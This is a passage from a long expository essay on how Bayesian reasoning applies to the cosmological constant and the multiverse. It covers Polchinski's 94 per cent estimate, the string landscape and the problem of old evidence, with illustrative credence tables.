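| Microwave background, with matter at 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Supernovae and microwave background | 0.71 |

To argue that the cosmological constant was zero, someone would have to show that at least two of the three lines of evidence were wrong, through errors that happened to give the same answer. The remaining possibility was that the missing energy density came from something equally smooth that was not a true constant.

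The physicist from the previous example can update again. Suppose she thinks flat space and a low density of matter were together 20 times as probable with a non-zero constant as without one. The errors that could have produced this combination, such as misjudging the masses of clusters, are independent of those that could have misled the supernova teams, so she can multiply the ratios. Her odds on a non-zero constant rise from 10:19 to 200:19, a credence of about 91 per cent.

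Her conclusion does not depend much on how far she trusts the supernova results. If she had put the chance of a supernova error at 30 per cent instead of 10, she would have ended at about 78 per cent. If she had agreed with Drell, Loredo and Wasserman that the supernovae were no evidence either way, she would still have reached 51 per cent.

### Who was persuaded

Some people remained unconvinced for good reasons. In October 1998 the cosmologist Peebles judged that the successes of the standard model of the expanding universe were impressive but "hardly enough for a convincing scientific case". He noted that the model had about as many free hypotheses as observations to satisfy, which reduces the credit it gets for fitting them.

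Measurements of the microwave background quickly shifted opinion towards flat space, and Bunn (2004) explains why they should have. His page *My Prior* shows his credences about the total density from around 1998, with a narrow spike at exactly the critical density, at which space is flat. A credence spread smoothly over all densities would give that exact value zero probability, and no measurement could raise it. Suppose the spike holds 10 per cent and the rest is spread evenly from 0 to 2 times the critical density. A measurement of 1.00 ± 0.05 then favours the spike by about 16 to 1 and raises its probability to 64 per cent. Bunn concludes that anyone who had taken flat space seriously beforehand should have been very confident of it by 2004, unless they disbelieved the data. He thought the data robust because several experiments using different techniques agreed.

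In January 2003, *Cosmological Parameters*, an essay subtitled "Fashion and Facts", still defended flat space without a constant. It accepted that space is nearly flat but held that the case for a constant was not beyond doubt. It relied on three tests with clusters of galaxies that gave a matter density between 0.6 and 1, which would leave at most 0.4 for the constant. The matter density was the right thing to challenge, because a high value would have removed one of the three lines of evidence for a constant. But a high value would not have explained the supernovae, and later measurements put the matter density at about 0.3.

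Accounts of the discovery differ on how sudden it was. Garriga and Vilenkin wrote in 1999 that the supernova result "came as a total surprise", while *One Hundred Years of the Cosmological Constant* credits the change of view to several advances in theory and observation. Both can be accurate, because a result that surprises someone who thought it very unlikely may seem to someone else like the last step in a long argument.

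Allzén's *Bayesian Unification in the History of Dark Matter* (2025) describes an earlier split of this kind. In the mid-1970s cosmologists accepted dark matter more readily than astronomers did, although both had the same observations. Many cosmologists already wanted the universe to contain a critical density of matter, and Allzén represents this as a higher prior.

In the 1990s particle physicists had a stronger reason to resist than astronomers did, because they already thought a small non-zero constant ridiculous. Suppose both groups accept the illustrative ratios of 10 and 20, which multiply to 200. Someone who started at 30 per cent ends at 99 per cent, and someone who started at 0.1 per cent ends at 17 per cent. The second person has weighed the evidence correctly, and only more evidence or a reason to think a small non-zero constant less ridiculous in the first place could persuade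 them.

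## After 1998: how the discovery moved credence among the explanations

Anyone who accepted the evidence for a small positive constant had to lose confidence in explanation (1), a mechanism that makes the constant exactly zero. Credences add up to 1, so the other explanations together gained whatever (1) lost. Each one's share of the gain depends on how credible it was in 1997 and how strongly it had led physicists to expect a non-zero value.

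Carroll describes the shift without assigning probabilities. A non-zero constant was almost impossible under (1). It was fairly likely under (4), the multiverse, and under (3), chance, though hardly anyone believed (3) to begin with. It was somewhat less likely under (2), a mechanism for a small non-zero value, because such a mechanism might well have made the constant far too small to detect. The discovery therefore moved credence from (1) to the rest, and Carroll says it led directly to a rise in physicists' credence in the multiverse.

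In *Fine tunings and quark masses*, a conference talk from July 1999, the particle physicist Donoghue (1999) called a cosmological constant of zero extremely difficult to understand, and a tiny non-zero one even harder if a mechanism had to produce it. But he said that if the constant varies from region to region, the newly measured value was reasonably typical of those that let matter clump together. He concluded only that this was a reason to take theories with a varying constant seriously.

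### Small, and not zero

The measured value combines two facts. The constant is tiny compared with the estimates from particle physics, which physicists knew long before 1998. It is also not zero, which was the news. Under any hypothesis $H$, the probability of both is

$$P(\text{small and non-zero} \mid H) = P(\text{small} \mid H) \times P(\text{non-zero} \mid \text{small}, H)$$

where "non-zero" means positive and large enough for astronomers to detect.

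Chance does as well as the multiverse on the second factor, because neither favours values near zero. If the constant lies in the narrow range that observations allowed in 1997, it is about equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only a small part of the range is too close to zero to detect.

Chance and the multiverse differ enormously on the first factor. If the large contributions to the vacuum energy are real, the probability that they cancel by accident is about $10^{-57}$, even with supersymmetry. Martel and colleagues calculated in 1997 that between 9 and 24 per cent of observers in a multiverse would find a constant below the highest value that observations then allowed. The discovery did not change the odds between chance and the multiverse, which were already heavily against chance.

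Any theory that does not favor zero predicts a nonzero constant, and Sorkin's argument from causal sets had even given roughly the right size. It is therefore misleading to credit the multiverse with a unique prediction that the constant is not zero, as Polchinski (2015) does in *String theory to the rescue*. The multiverse's advantage over chance is that it also explains why the constant is small.

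### Working the update

Putting numbers on Carroll's account shows how much the result depends on the priors. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody recorded the credences physicists held in 1997. The priors are those a physicist might have held just before the discovery, so they already reflect the constant's smallness, and the chance explanation starts at about zero.

Each likelihood is the probability, under one explanation, of just the news that the constant is not zero. The hypothesis that the constant is exactly zero gets 0.01, because the astronomers may have been misled. A mechanism that makes the constant small gets 0.1. Chance and the multiverse get 0.5 each, because under either one the constant could also have been negative or too small to detect. Of two physicists, the sympathiser starts with 5 per cent credence in the multiverse and the sceptic with 0.5 per cent.

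| Explanation | Likelihood | Sympathiser before | Sympathiser after | Sceptic before | Sceptic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Mechanism for exactly zero | 0.01 | 85% | 20% | 89.5% | 42% |
| (2) Mechanism for a small value | 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 10% | 47% |
| (3) Chance | 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| (4) Multiverse | 0.5 | 5% | 57% | 0.5% | 12% |

For the sympathiser, prior times likelihood is 0.0085 for exact zero, 0.010 for a small-value mechanism and 0.025 for the multiverse, a total of 0.0435. The multiverse's share is 0.025/0.0435, or about 57 per cent.

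A physicist who doubts the estimate of the vacuum energy might give chance a prior of 0.1 per cent instead of zero, which rises to about 1 per cent in the sympathiser's calculation. The discovery favours chance by the same factor as the multiverse, but chance remains unlikely because its prior was so low.

The least certain likelihood is the 0.1 for explanation (2), because nobody knows the mechanism. If the remainder was equally likely to fall in any of the 80 powers of ten from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-120}$ in Planck units, the probability of a detectable value was only about 0.01. If a formula naturally gave a value close to today's matter density, the likelihood should be 0.5 or more.

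| Likelihood of a non-zero constant under (2) | Sympathiser's credence in the multiverse | Sceptic's credence in the multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 4% |

Physicists can also easily count the same consideration twice here. Carroll says that they gave (2) a lower prior than (1) because a mechanism that stops just below the limit of observation was harder to imagine. But if some mechanism leaves a remainder, the oddity of its stopping just below the limit is a reason to assign a low likelihood. A physicist who has already used that oddity to lower the prior shouldn't use it again to lower the likelihood.

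Moving it entirely into the likelihood might give priors of 50 per cent for exact zero, 45 per cent for a small-value mechanism and 5 per cent for the multiverse. With the original likelihoods, the multiverse then has a posterior probability of only 33 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the small-value mechanism.

### How a low prior survives a strong result

For both physicists, the discovery favours the multiverse over all its rivals taken together by about 26 to 1. The sceptic still thinks the multiverse is probably false, but not because she discounts the evidence. Her credence in the multiverse rises to 23 times what it was, while the sympathiser's rises to about 11 times.

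Counting cases makes this clearer. Suppose there are 20,000 situations that all looked to the sceptic as physics did in 1997. By her priors, the multiverse is the right explanation in 100 of them, and astronomers detect a non-zero constant in 50 of those. A small-value mechanism is right in 2,000, and astronomers detect a non-zero constant in 200 of those. The constant is exactly zero in the other 17,900, but errors produce a convincing signal in 179 of them. Astronomers therefore announce a non-zero constant in 429 situations, and the multiverse is the right explanation in only 50 of them.

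With these likelihoods and a prior of 10 per cent for the small-value mechanism, the multiverse ends up with a probability above 50 per cent only if its prior was above about 3.7 per cent. One physicist's prior is above that threshold and the other's is below it, so they can disagree about whether we live in a multiverse even if they agree about every observation.

Better observations of the constant will not settle their disagreement. Even if astronomers rule out an exact zero completely, the sceptic's credence in the multiverse will rise only from 12 to 20 per cent, because she will still consider a small-value mechanism four times as probable. More precise measurements would help only if someone proposed a mechanism that predicts a particular value.

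Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019) defend the sceptic's position in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*. They note that enough evidence should eventually bring all reasonable people to the same conclusion, but that someone who starts out strongly unconvinced should not give a hypothesis a high probability until the evidence is overwhelming. They think such evidence has to come from observation.

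An independent finding that was ten times as probable with a multiverse as without one would raise the sceptic's credence in a multiverse from 12 per cent to 57, the sympathiser's current figure. Donoghue suggested a candidate: the strength of the Higgs field, which gives quarks their masses. If the field were more than about five times as strong, with everything else the same, no atomic nucleus heavier than a single proton would survive. Its actual strength is reasonably typical of those that allow complex chemistry.

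However, Donoghue also noted that θ (theta), which measures a possible asymmetry in the strong nuclear force, does not fit this explanation. It is many orders of magnitude smaller than observers need it to be. If θ varied across a multiverse with no preference for small values, we should expect to measure a much larger value. This doesn't refute the multiverse, because a separate mechanism could make θ small. But anyone who counts the Higgs field in favour of anthropic selection should count θ against it as a general explanation of the constants.

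### What could justify 5 per cent, or 0.5

The multiverse can explain the constant only if the constant can take different values, there are enough possible values for some to fall in the tiny range that allows galaxies, and some process created regions with those values. A physicist who gives these claims probabilities of 40, 25 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a prior of 5 per cent. Another who gives them 10, 10 and 50 per cent gets 0.5 per cent, so moderate disagreements about the first two claims produce a tenfold difference in the prior.

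Knowing that the constant is small then affects these figures in two opposite ways. It eliminates chance, which leaves more credence for the other explanations, but it also favours mechanisms over a multiverse, because only mechanisms guarantee a small value. For someone who at first gave chance about 80 per cent, the two effects roughly cancel.

Supporters of the higher prior can point out that the ingredients are not exotic. Polchinski lists quantum mechanics, general relativity and a spacetime whose building blocks can settle into many long-lasting states. The first two are well established. Nobody knows whether the third is true, but the building blocks of ordinary matter can settle into many such states. Donoghue mentions that in one version of inflation a field can freeze at different random values in different regions, so at least one theory that physicists already took seriously lets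 constants vary. String theory may be another source of varying constants.

The lower prior has support too. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes recall the Georgi–Glashow model, a 1970s theory that united three of the forces of nature. It was elegant, built on very successful physics, and was far more appealing than any rival. They say physicists should have been almost certain of it on purely theoretical grounds. But it required protons to decay, and experimenters looked for this decay without seeing it. They also object to how far multiverse theories extrapolate. The Planck energy is 15 powers of ten above anything accelerators reach, a bigger jump than from the size of a grain of salt to that of the Moon.

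The most familiar objection, that countless unobservable universes are extravagant, is weaker than it looks because a theory's simplicity is usually judged by its assumptions. Polchinski observes that a larger volume of space does not make general relativity more complicated, so a theory that implies infinite space is no more complicated than one that implies a small closed universe. Extra regions lower a theory's prior only if it needs extra assumptions to produce them.

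Some critics would not assign a prior at all. George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in 2014 that only testable theories should count as science, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science* (2015). That might be a good rule for deciding what to publish or fund, but it does not make distant regions with other constants less likely to exist. Turning the objection into a prior of exactly zero would be worse, because no evidence could raise it.

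### Making room for theories nobody has proposed

The two physicists divided all their credence among four explanations. Adding the catch-all hypothesis requires a prior and a likelihood for it, and the likelihood is harder to choose. The catch-all should cover only what fits none of the four descriptions, such as the possibility that quantum fields never contributed to the vacuum energy in the way physicists suppose. Explanations (1) and (2) already consist mostly of mechanisms that nobody has found, so a broader catch-all would count some unknown theories twice.

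Let the sympathiser set aside 30 per cent for the catch-all in 1997 and shrink her other priors in proportion, so that the multiverse starts at 3.5 per cent. The result then depends on how likely a non-zero constant was if the truth is something nobody has thought of:

| Likelihood under the catch-all | Multiverse after 1998 | Catch-all after 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 50% |
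| 0.5 | 10% | 83% |

Nobody can calculate which row is right. Physicists of the 1990s expected better theories to make the constant vanish, which favours a low figure, but their expectation rested on a symmetry that nobody had found, which favours a high one. Any theory proposed after 1998 will certainly fit a non-zero constant, because theorists now build their theories to fit it. Choosing 0.5 for that reason would be a mistake, since the fit is little evidence of what an unknown true theory would have led them to expect before the discovery.

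The catch-all lowers the probability of all four named explanations without changing the odds among them, so the multiverse can be the best explanation we have and still probably be false.

### Polchinski's 94 per cent

The best-known estimate of the probability of a multiverse comes from Polchinski, who called it "quasi-Bayesian" in a paper for a conference in Munich in December 2015. He started at 50 per cent, because a multiverse seemed easy to make. He then halved the probability that there is no multiverse three times: to 25 per cent because the cosmological constant is not enormous, to about 12 per cent because it is not zero, and to about 6 per cent because string theory most likely predicts a multiverse. That left a probability of about 94 per cent for a multiverse.

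He considered each halving cautious. He said that every known theory that predicts a definite constant makes it either enormous or exactly zero, and that those predicting zero have an unbroken supersymmetry that our world lacks. Theories with an adjustable constant can fit any value, but he expected a final theory to have no such freedom. If he had considered only known theories, the constant's smallness would therefore have raised his credence in the multiverse to nearly 100 per cent. He kept it lower because the right theory might still be undiscovered.

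However, halving a probability takes a likelihood ratio of more than 2. The odds on a multiverse go from 1:1 to 3:1, then 7:1, then 15:1, so the three steps use ratios of 3, about 2.3 and about 2.1, which multiply to 15. Three ratios of 2 would multiply to 8 and give the multiverse a probability of 89 per cent.

The difference looks minor from a prior of 50 per cent, but it is large from a low one:

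| Prior for a multiverse | Three likelihood ratios of 2 (total 8) | Total likelihood ratio of 15 | Halving the no-multiverse probability three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| 5% | 30% | 44% | 88% |
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.5% |

The last column cannot be right as a general method, because it would make someone who is certain that there is no multiverse 87.5 per cent confident that there is one. Polchinski applied the halvings only to his own starting point, where they correspond to reasonable likelihood ratios. But evidence of the strength he gave it would raise a credence of 1 per cent only to about 13 per cent.

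His ratio for the non-zero constant, about 2.3, is much smaller than the 26 to 1 in the illustrative update. He still reaches a more confident conclusion, 94 per cent, mostly because he was already at 75 per cent after taking the constant's smallness into account. At the same stage, the sympathiser was at 5 per cent and the sceptic at half a per cent.

### The critics and the reply

Quanta Magazine reported that critics of the multiverse ridiculed the figure online. Some objections were more substantial, and the most obvious is that the prior was freely chosen. When Carroll put the probability of the multiverse at about 50 per cent in a talk, Woit (2016) remarked in *Quick Items* that he would give the same number for any yes-or-no question he knew nothing about. The remark was a joke, but the objection is fair and serious, because a prior based on ignorance depends on how the question divides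 the possibilities. Someone who lists four explanations, including the multiverse, and is equally ignorant about each would give the multiverse a prior of 25 per cent.

Alonso-Serrano and Jannes object that the steps are not independent, though they do not say where they overlap. One overlap appears in Polchinski's follow-up paper, which describes the estimate as "four factors of two", one for each of four arguments: conventional physics has failed to explain why the constant is not large, the multiverse has succeeded, the multiverse predicted a non-zero value, and string theory leads to a multiverse. Four likelihood ratios of 2 applied to even odds do give 94 per cent. But the first two arguments make a single comparison, since a likelihood ratio already compares one hypothesis's success with the other's failure. Counting them once brings the figure back to 89 per cent.

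The argument from string theory is not wholly independent of the discovery either. According to Carroll, finding a non-zero constant helped lead string theorists to realise how many different states their theory allows. In a reply to Carroll, Woit also denies that there is yet an actual theory that anyone could use to calculate probabilities for those states.

Alonso-Serrano and Jannes also parody the method. They write that, by the same calculation, any four gaps in the theory of evolution give a probability of 93.75 per cent that God made the universe in seven days. The parody works against anyone who just counts unsolved problems and halves a probability for each one. It works less well against Bayes' rule, where the result depends on whether the rival made those gaps more probable and how credible it was beforehand. Even if each gap favoured creation by 2 to 1, a prior of one in a million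 would rise only to 16 in a million.

Unknown theories are the hardest part of the estimate to assess. In *Theories Don't Have Probabilities*, Briggs says this style of argument relies on a false dichotomy. "Multiverse" and "no multiverse" do cover every possibility, but "no multiverse" combines theories, many of them unknown, and it has no definite likelihood until someone decides how much weight to give each.

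Polchinski thought that the known theories without a multiverse had essentially failed to explain the constant's smallness. The ratio of 3 in his first step therefore amounts to giving a third of the no-multiverse credence, or about 17 per cent of his total credence, to undiscovered theories that would explain it as well as the multiverse does. Someone who puts more weight on our ignorance of quantum gravity might give those theories nine-tenths of the no-multiverse credence instead. The constant's smallness would then raise that person's credence in the multiverse from 50 per cent to only 53, compared with 75 for Polchinski.

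In his follow-up, Polchinski blamed himself for framing the issue in terms of probability. He wrote that Bayesian analysis was "not even one percent of the point", which was the physics. He had wanted a rough guide to where to put his effort, and joked that people would have laughed less if he had written the result in binary, as 0.1111. He also said that he would have reached a higher figure if he had given more weight to his own long record of failed attempts to explain the constant by ordinary means, but he had kept it down to allow for "unknown unknowns".

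This is a reasonable defence of how he used the number. At the Munich conference David Gross, a Nobel laureate and supporter of string theory, defined confidence in a theory as the decision to continue working on it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein replied that this was a low standard, but it can be the right one for choosing a research topic. A 12 per cent chance of explaining the cosmological constant would justify many careers. But Polchinski also wrote that he believed in the multiverse "with a fairly high degree of probability". The physics alone is not enough to justify that belief, because his arguments concern likelihoods, and a high probability also requires a prior that is not too low.

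He was careful not to make too much of the 94 per cent, though some of his critics missed this. He compared it with a result of two standard errors, which often goes away, and contrasted it with the five standard errors that physicists had required for the Higgs particle. Even this comparison is generous, because standard errors describe how rarely chance would produce a signal when nothing is there, while his 94 per cent is a posterior that depends on his prior. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, worries that people miss such distinctions when they hear that a theory has Bayesian "confirmation", a term that covers even the sceptic's rise from 0.5 to 12 per cent.

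Polchinski had not wanted the multiverse to be true. He was Weinberg's colleague at the University of Texas when Weinberg developed the anthropic argument, and it upset him deeply because it turned a number he had hoped to calculate into an accident of where we live. Shortly before the discovery, he told Carroll that if astronomers found a cosmological constant, Carroll could have his office, because physics would be over. When he and Raphael Bousso later showed how string theory could produce the varying constants Weinberg needed, he pressed Bousso to cut some of the most anthropic passages.

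None of this changes a likelihood, but it affects how much weight to give his judgement. Someone who badly wants an argument to fail has a good reason to look for its flaws, so his conversion is better evidence than an enthusiast's approval would be. By 2015, though, he could no longer be considered a reluctant outsider, because he had published one of the theory's founding papers 15 years earlier.

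## 2000 to 2018: when a theoretical result counts as evidence

In 2000 Polchinski and Bousso published a calculation suggesting that string theory allows an enormous number of different values of the cosmological constant, as explanation (4), the multiverse, requires. They reported no new observation, but according to Carroll many physicists raised their credence in a multiverse when they realised that string theory and inflation seemed to predict one. Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new evidence, so it is not obvious how a calculation about already known facts could justify the change.

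### A hundred fluxes

String theory replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. It is consistent only if space has six or seven extra dimensions, which must be curled up too small to see. Fields can thread the holes in these dimensions, much as a magnetic field threads a ring. A field trapped this way is called a *flux*, and its energy contributes to the cosmological constant in the three large dimensions.

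Bousso and Polchinski (2000), in *Quantization of Four-form Fluxes and Dynamical Neutralization of the Cosmological Constant*, argue that each flux comes only in whole units. With $J$ kinds of flux, the vacuum energy is

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{bare}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{J} n_i^2 q_i^2$$

where $n_i$ is the number of units of each flux and $q_i$ is the size of one unit. All the other contributions are in $\lambda_{\text{bare}}$, which has to be negative here. The fluxes must cancel it to within about $10^{-120}$ in Planck units to match our universe.

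A single flux can't do this, because adding one unit changes the energy by far too much. The steps were about $10^{-75}$ even in the most favourable case Bousso and Polchinski considered. *Dark energy* (2022) points out that choosing a much smaller unit would only move the fine-tuning from the constant to the flux.

Many fluxes together can fill the gaps. Suppose $\lambda_{\text{bare}}$ is −½ and every unit has roughly the same size $q$. The sum of the $n_i^2 q_i^2$ must then be almost exactly 1. Each combination of fluxes is a point on a grid in $J$ dimensions with spacing $q$, and the combinations that work lie in a spherical shell with a radius of 1 and a thickness of $10^{-120}$. The number of points in the shell is roughly its volume divided by the volume per point:

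$$N \approx \frac{2\pi^{J/2}}{\Gamma(J/2)} \times \frac{10^{-120}}{q^J}$$

The first factor is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in $J$ dimensions (Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions). For 100 fluxes this area is $2.4 \times 10^{-38}$, so the shell has a volume of $2.4 \times 10^{-158}$. If $q$ is 1/40, each point takes up a volume of $40^{-100}$, or $6 \times 10^{-161}$, and about 380 points fall inside the shell. The table gives the spacing at which just one point falls inside.

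| Kinds of flux | Size of one unit in Planck units |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2 \times 10^{-120}$ |
| 2 | $2.5 \times 10^{-60}$ |
| 10 | $1.4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 36 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.027 |

Seven extra dimensions in the simplest shape, a seven-dimensional doughnut, give 36 fluxes. More complicated shapes have more holes and so allow more fluxes, and Bousso and Polchinski considered 100 large but not unrealistic.

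The count is too high, because reversing a flux doesn't change its energy. With 100 fluxes, each combination has up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, copies with the same vacuum energy. Allowing for these copies reduces the necessary unit from about 1/38 to about 1/75. That is still not tiny, so the model can produce a tiny cosmological constant without any very small input.

It also describes how regions with different constants could form. A bubble in which one flux has lost a unit can appear and expand. With these numbers, a typical jump changes the vacuum energy by a few thousandths of the Planck density, so our region's predecessor had an enormous vacuum energy. Earlier models lowered the constant in tiny steps, which left the universe empty. After a large final jump, a period of inflation can instead fill the new region with matter.

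Bousso and Polchinski held the size and shape of the extra dimensions fixed and called their model artificial. But the fluxes push on the extra dimensions, which might expand or collapse. The review *Dynamics of dark energy* (2006) identifies this as the problem they left open. In 2003 Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi proposed a solution in three steps. Fluxes fix the shape of the extra dimensions, quantum effects fix their overall size in a state with negative vacuum energy, and adding an object called an antibrane raises the energy to slightly above zero. The resulting state would eventually decay but could last far longer than the present age of the universe.

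The same year, Leonard Susskind named the whole collection of such states the *string landscape*. People often say it has $10^{500}$ states. Polchinski calls this figure a stand-in for a very indefinite count that comes from raising a small whole number to a large power. For example, 500 fluxes with ten possible values each would give $10^{500}$ states. If that many states had vacuum energies spread evenly over the Planck range, about $10^{380}$ would be within $10^{-120}$ of zero, so the explanation does not depend on the exact count.

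The discovery of 1998 helped to prompt this work. Anyone who already raised their credence in a multiverse because of that discovery should not raise it again just because theorists responded to it. But the number of states that string theory allows is a mathematical fact, whatever led people to look for it. Their motive affects only how far we should trust the calculation, since theorists who hope to find many states may be slow to notice obstacles.

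### Old evidence and the orbit of Mercury

The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known about this discrepancy for over half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. Physicists found the argument very persuasive, and Einstein reported heart palpitations.

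Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, argues that Bayes' rule can't explain why they were persuaded. Let $E$ be the fact about Mercury and $T$ be general relativity. In 1915 physicists were already certain of $E$, so $P(E)$ was 1, and so was $P(E \mid T)$. Then

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(E)} = \frac{1 \times P(T)}{1} = P(T)$$

and the credence does not change. This is the *problem of old evidence*. It makes little difference if physicists were only 99.9 per cent sure of $E$, because a theory that entails $E$ would then rise from 10 per cent to just 10.01. Glymour points out that Copernicus and Newton also argued from facts established long before their theories, so a rule that ignores old evidence would dismiss some of the best arguments in science.

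Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two questions: why Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose in 1915, and why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for the theory today, when everybody has long known about the orbit and the theory and nobody's confidence is rising.

### Imagining that we did not know

In the 1980s the philosopher Colin Howson proposed measuring a fact's support for a theory by how much our odds on the theory would change if we learned the fact now for the first time. We routinely judge whether a coin is fair in this way. After three tosses, we ask how probable the result was beforehand, although we already know it. Suppose a physicist who had never heard of the excess precession of Mercury's orbit gave general relativity a 10 per cent chance, and thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an excess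 of that size if the theory was false. Learning of the excess would raise her credence in the theory to about 92 per cent.

Glymour anticipated this reply and doubted that scientists have such imaginary credences. Belief in Mercury's excess grew gradually, whereas a coin lands at a definite moment. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the excess in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially larger figure around 1890. Both used an approximation that might have produced the whole effect by mistake, and an independent calculation by Eric Doolittle removed that doubt only in 1912. So it isn't clear how far back a physicist in 1915 should have gone to imagine not knowing about the excess.

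Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that we can't simply delete a fact from a person's knowledge when other things they know imply it. Garber also notes that a hypothetical rise in confidence doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style*, answers the worry about dates by treating likelihoods as part of the logic of the hypotheses rather than as anyone's past opinions. Whatever the year, general relativity entails Mercury's excess, and the only rival theory makes it extremely unlikely. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) also holds that there was never a real problem, because $P(E \mid T)$ is the probability that $E$ would have if $T$ were true, not our present confidence in $E$. However, it warns that people who know a fact may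 overestimate how strongly a theory led them to expect it.

This seems the right answer when the hypotheses have definite implications, as they do for Mercury. It is less helpful for the cosmological constant. Nobody has described the mechanism in explanation (2), so nobody could determine, in 1915 or any other year, how probable it makes a small constant.

### Learning what a theory implies

Garber argues that what Einstein learned in 1915 was that general relativity entails Mercury's excess. Bayes' rule normally assumes a perfect reasoner who sees every logical consequence and so could never learn this. Garber relaxes this assumption and shows that a person can consistently be unsure whether $T$ entails $E$, and that learning that it does can raise their credence in $T$.

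But Garber proves only that it *can* do so, and saying when it does is harder. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, assumed that a theory becomes no less credible when we learn that it implies either $E$ or its opposite, without learning which. Sprenger objects that making definite predictions is a reason to investigate a theory, not to believe it. The assumption also means that if the two implications seemed equally likely beforehand, discovering that the theory implies $E$ must at least double its probability, which is impossible for any theory already above 50 per cent.

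Howson's more basic objection is that, if Garber is right, a truth of pure mathematics confirmed general relativity and Mercury's orbit did not. This contradicts what nearly all physicists, including Einstein, have said. Discovering that the theory entails the orbit raised physicists' confidence, but Howson argues that the orbit was the evidence.

In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced strict entailment with explanation. In their version, a scientist learns whether a theory adequately explains the fact and whether its closest competitor does. If these two claims meet four conditions, learning that the theory explains the fact raises the theory's probability. Howson replies that our background knowledge already settles what counts as an adequate explanation, so a perfect reasoner would know whether the theory provides one, just as she would know what it entails.

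Sprenger's proposal combines Howson's imaginary credences with Garber's discovery. Let $R$ be the claim that $T$ accounts for $E$. Sprenger makes three assumptions:

1. If $T$ is true and accounts for $E$, then $E$ is certain, or nearly so.
2. If $T$ is false, learning $R$ has no effect on the probability of $E$. Sprenger's example is a man who has cancelled a ski trip and mentions that he would have bought a new jacket for it. This doesn't affect our estimate of whether he will buy one.
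3. If $T$ is true but does not account for $E$, then $E$ is not too probable. If $R$ is equally likely whether $T$ is true or false, it is enough that $E$ is less than certain.

From these he proves that learning $R$ raises the probability of $T$, given $E$. The credences belong to an imagined scientist who understands the theories but does not know all the observations, so Glymour's question about whose credences these are remains. Kinney (2019) accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument, but claims that the proofs of Sprenger and of Hartmann and Fitelson fail to extend it to theories that make a fact probable without entailing it. The multiverse is such a theory, because it makes observers likely to measure a small constant without fixing its value.

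### The smallness of the constant as old evidence

The constant's smallness was old evidence by 2000, but Sprenger's method shows how the calculation could still matter. Suppose a physicist in 1999, setting the smallness aside, gives string theory a probability of 30 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that string theory has enough states, and some way of producing them, for observers to be almost certain to find a small constant. If it does not, or if string theory is false, she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some unknown mechanism makes the constant small.

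Taking the smallness into account raises her credence in string theory to 39 per cent, because the theory has one more possible way of explaining it:

$$\frac{0.3 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.3)}{0.3 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.3) + 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.39$$

If calculations then convince her that the states exist, the bracket becomes 1 and her credence rises to 59 per cent. If they convince her that the states do not exist, her credence falls to 30 per cent.

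Garber and Howson are each partly right about this example. The calculation was all she learned in 2000, but it supports string theory only because the constant is small. If she hadn't known how large the constant is, counting the states would have left her at 30 per cent.

It is harder to imagine not knowing that the constant is small than to imagine not knowing Mercury's orbit, because the existence of galaxies already implies a small constant. A physicist who forgot the measurements but remembered that galaxies exist would still assign a small constant a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, so it would support none of them. The philosopher Stephen Leeds argued in 2007 that the fine-tuning of our universe is old evidence of this kind and can't support a multiverse.

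*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) takes the opposite side, using an argument from Cory Juhl. Our existence is surely evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. This inference works only if the probability of our existence under that hypothesis is less than 1, even though we have always known that we exist. A physicist may therefore set aside her knowledge that galaxies and observers exist, along with her knowledge of the constant's size, but she must then count these facts together as a single piece of evidence.

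Garber also notes that a scientist who builds a theory to explain a fact learns nothing new by finding that it does. So if a multiverse was invented to account for the constants, its likelihood still counts in its favour, but finding that it explains them adds nothing. But physicists developed string theory for other purposes and at first hoped it would give unique values for measurable quantities, so its many states were a surprise. Polchinski counts its ability to explain a small non-zero constant as an unexpected success.

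### Evidence for a theory and evidence for a multiverse

Even if a result supports string theory, and string theory entails a multiverse, it doesn't follow that the result supports a multiverse.

Consider a theory $T$ that entails a multiverse, a group of other multiverse theories, and the hypothesis that there is no multiverse:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
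|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Other multiverse theories | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| No multiverse | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The evidence raises the credence in $T$ from 0.2 to 0.33 but lowers the credence in a multiverse from 0.6 to 0.44. Most of the initial credence in a multiverse was in the other multiverse theories, under which the evidence was improbable. The probability of the evidence given a multiverse is the weighted average of 0.6 under $T$ and 0.1 under the other multiverse theories, or about 0.27, which is lower than the 0.5 without a multiverse. The credence in a multiverse would have risen only if the evidence had had a probability above 0.45 under the other multiverse theories.

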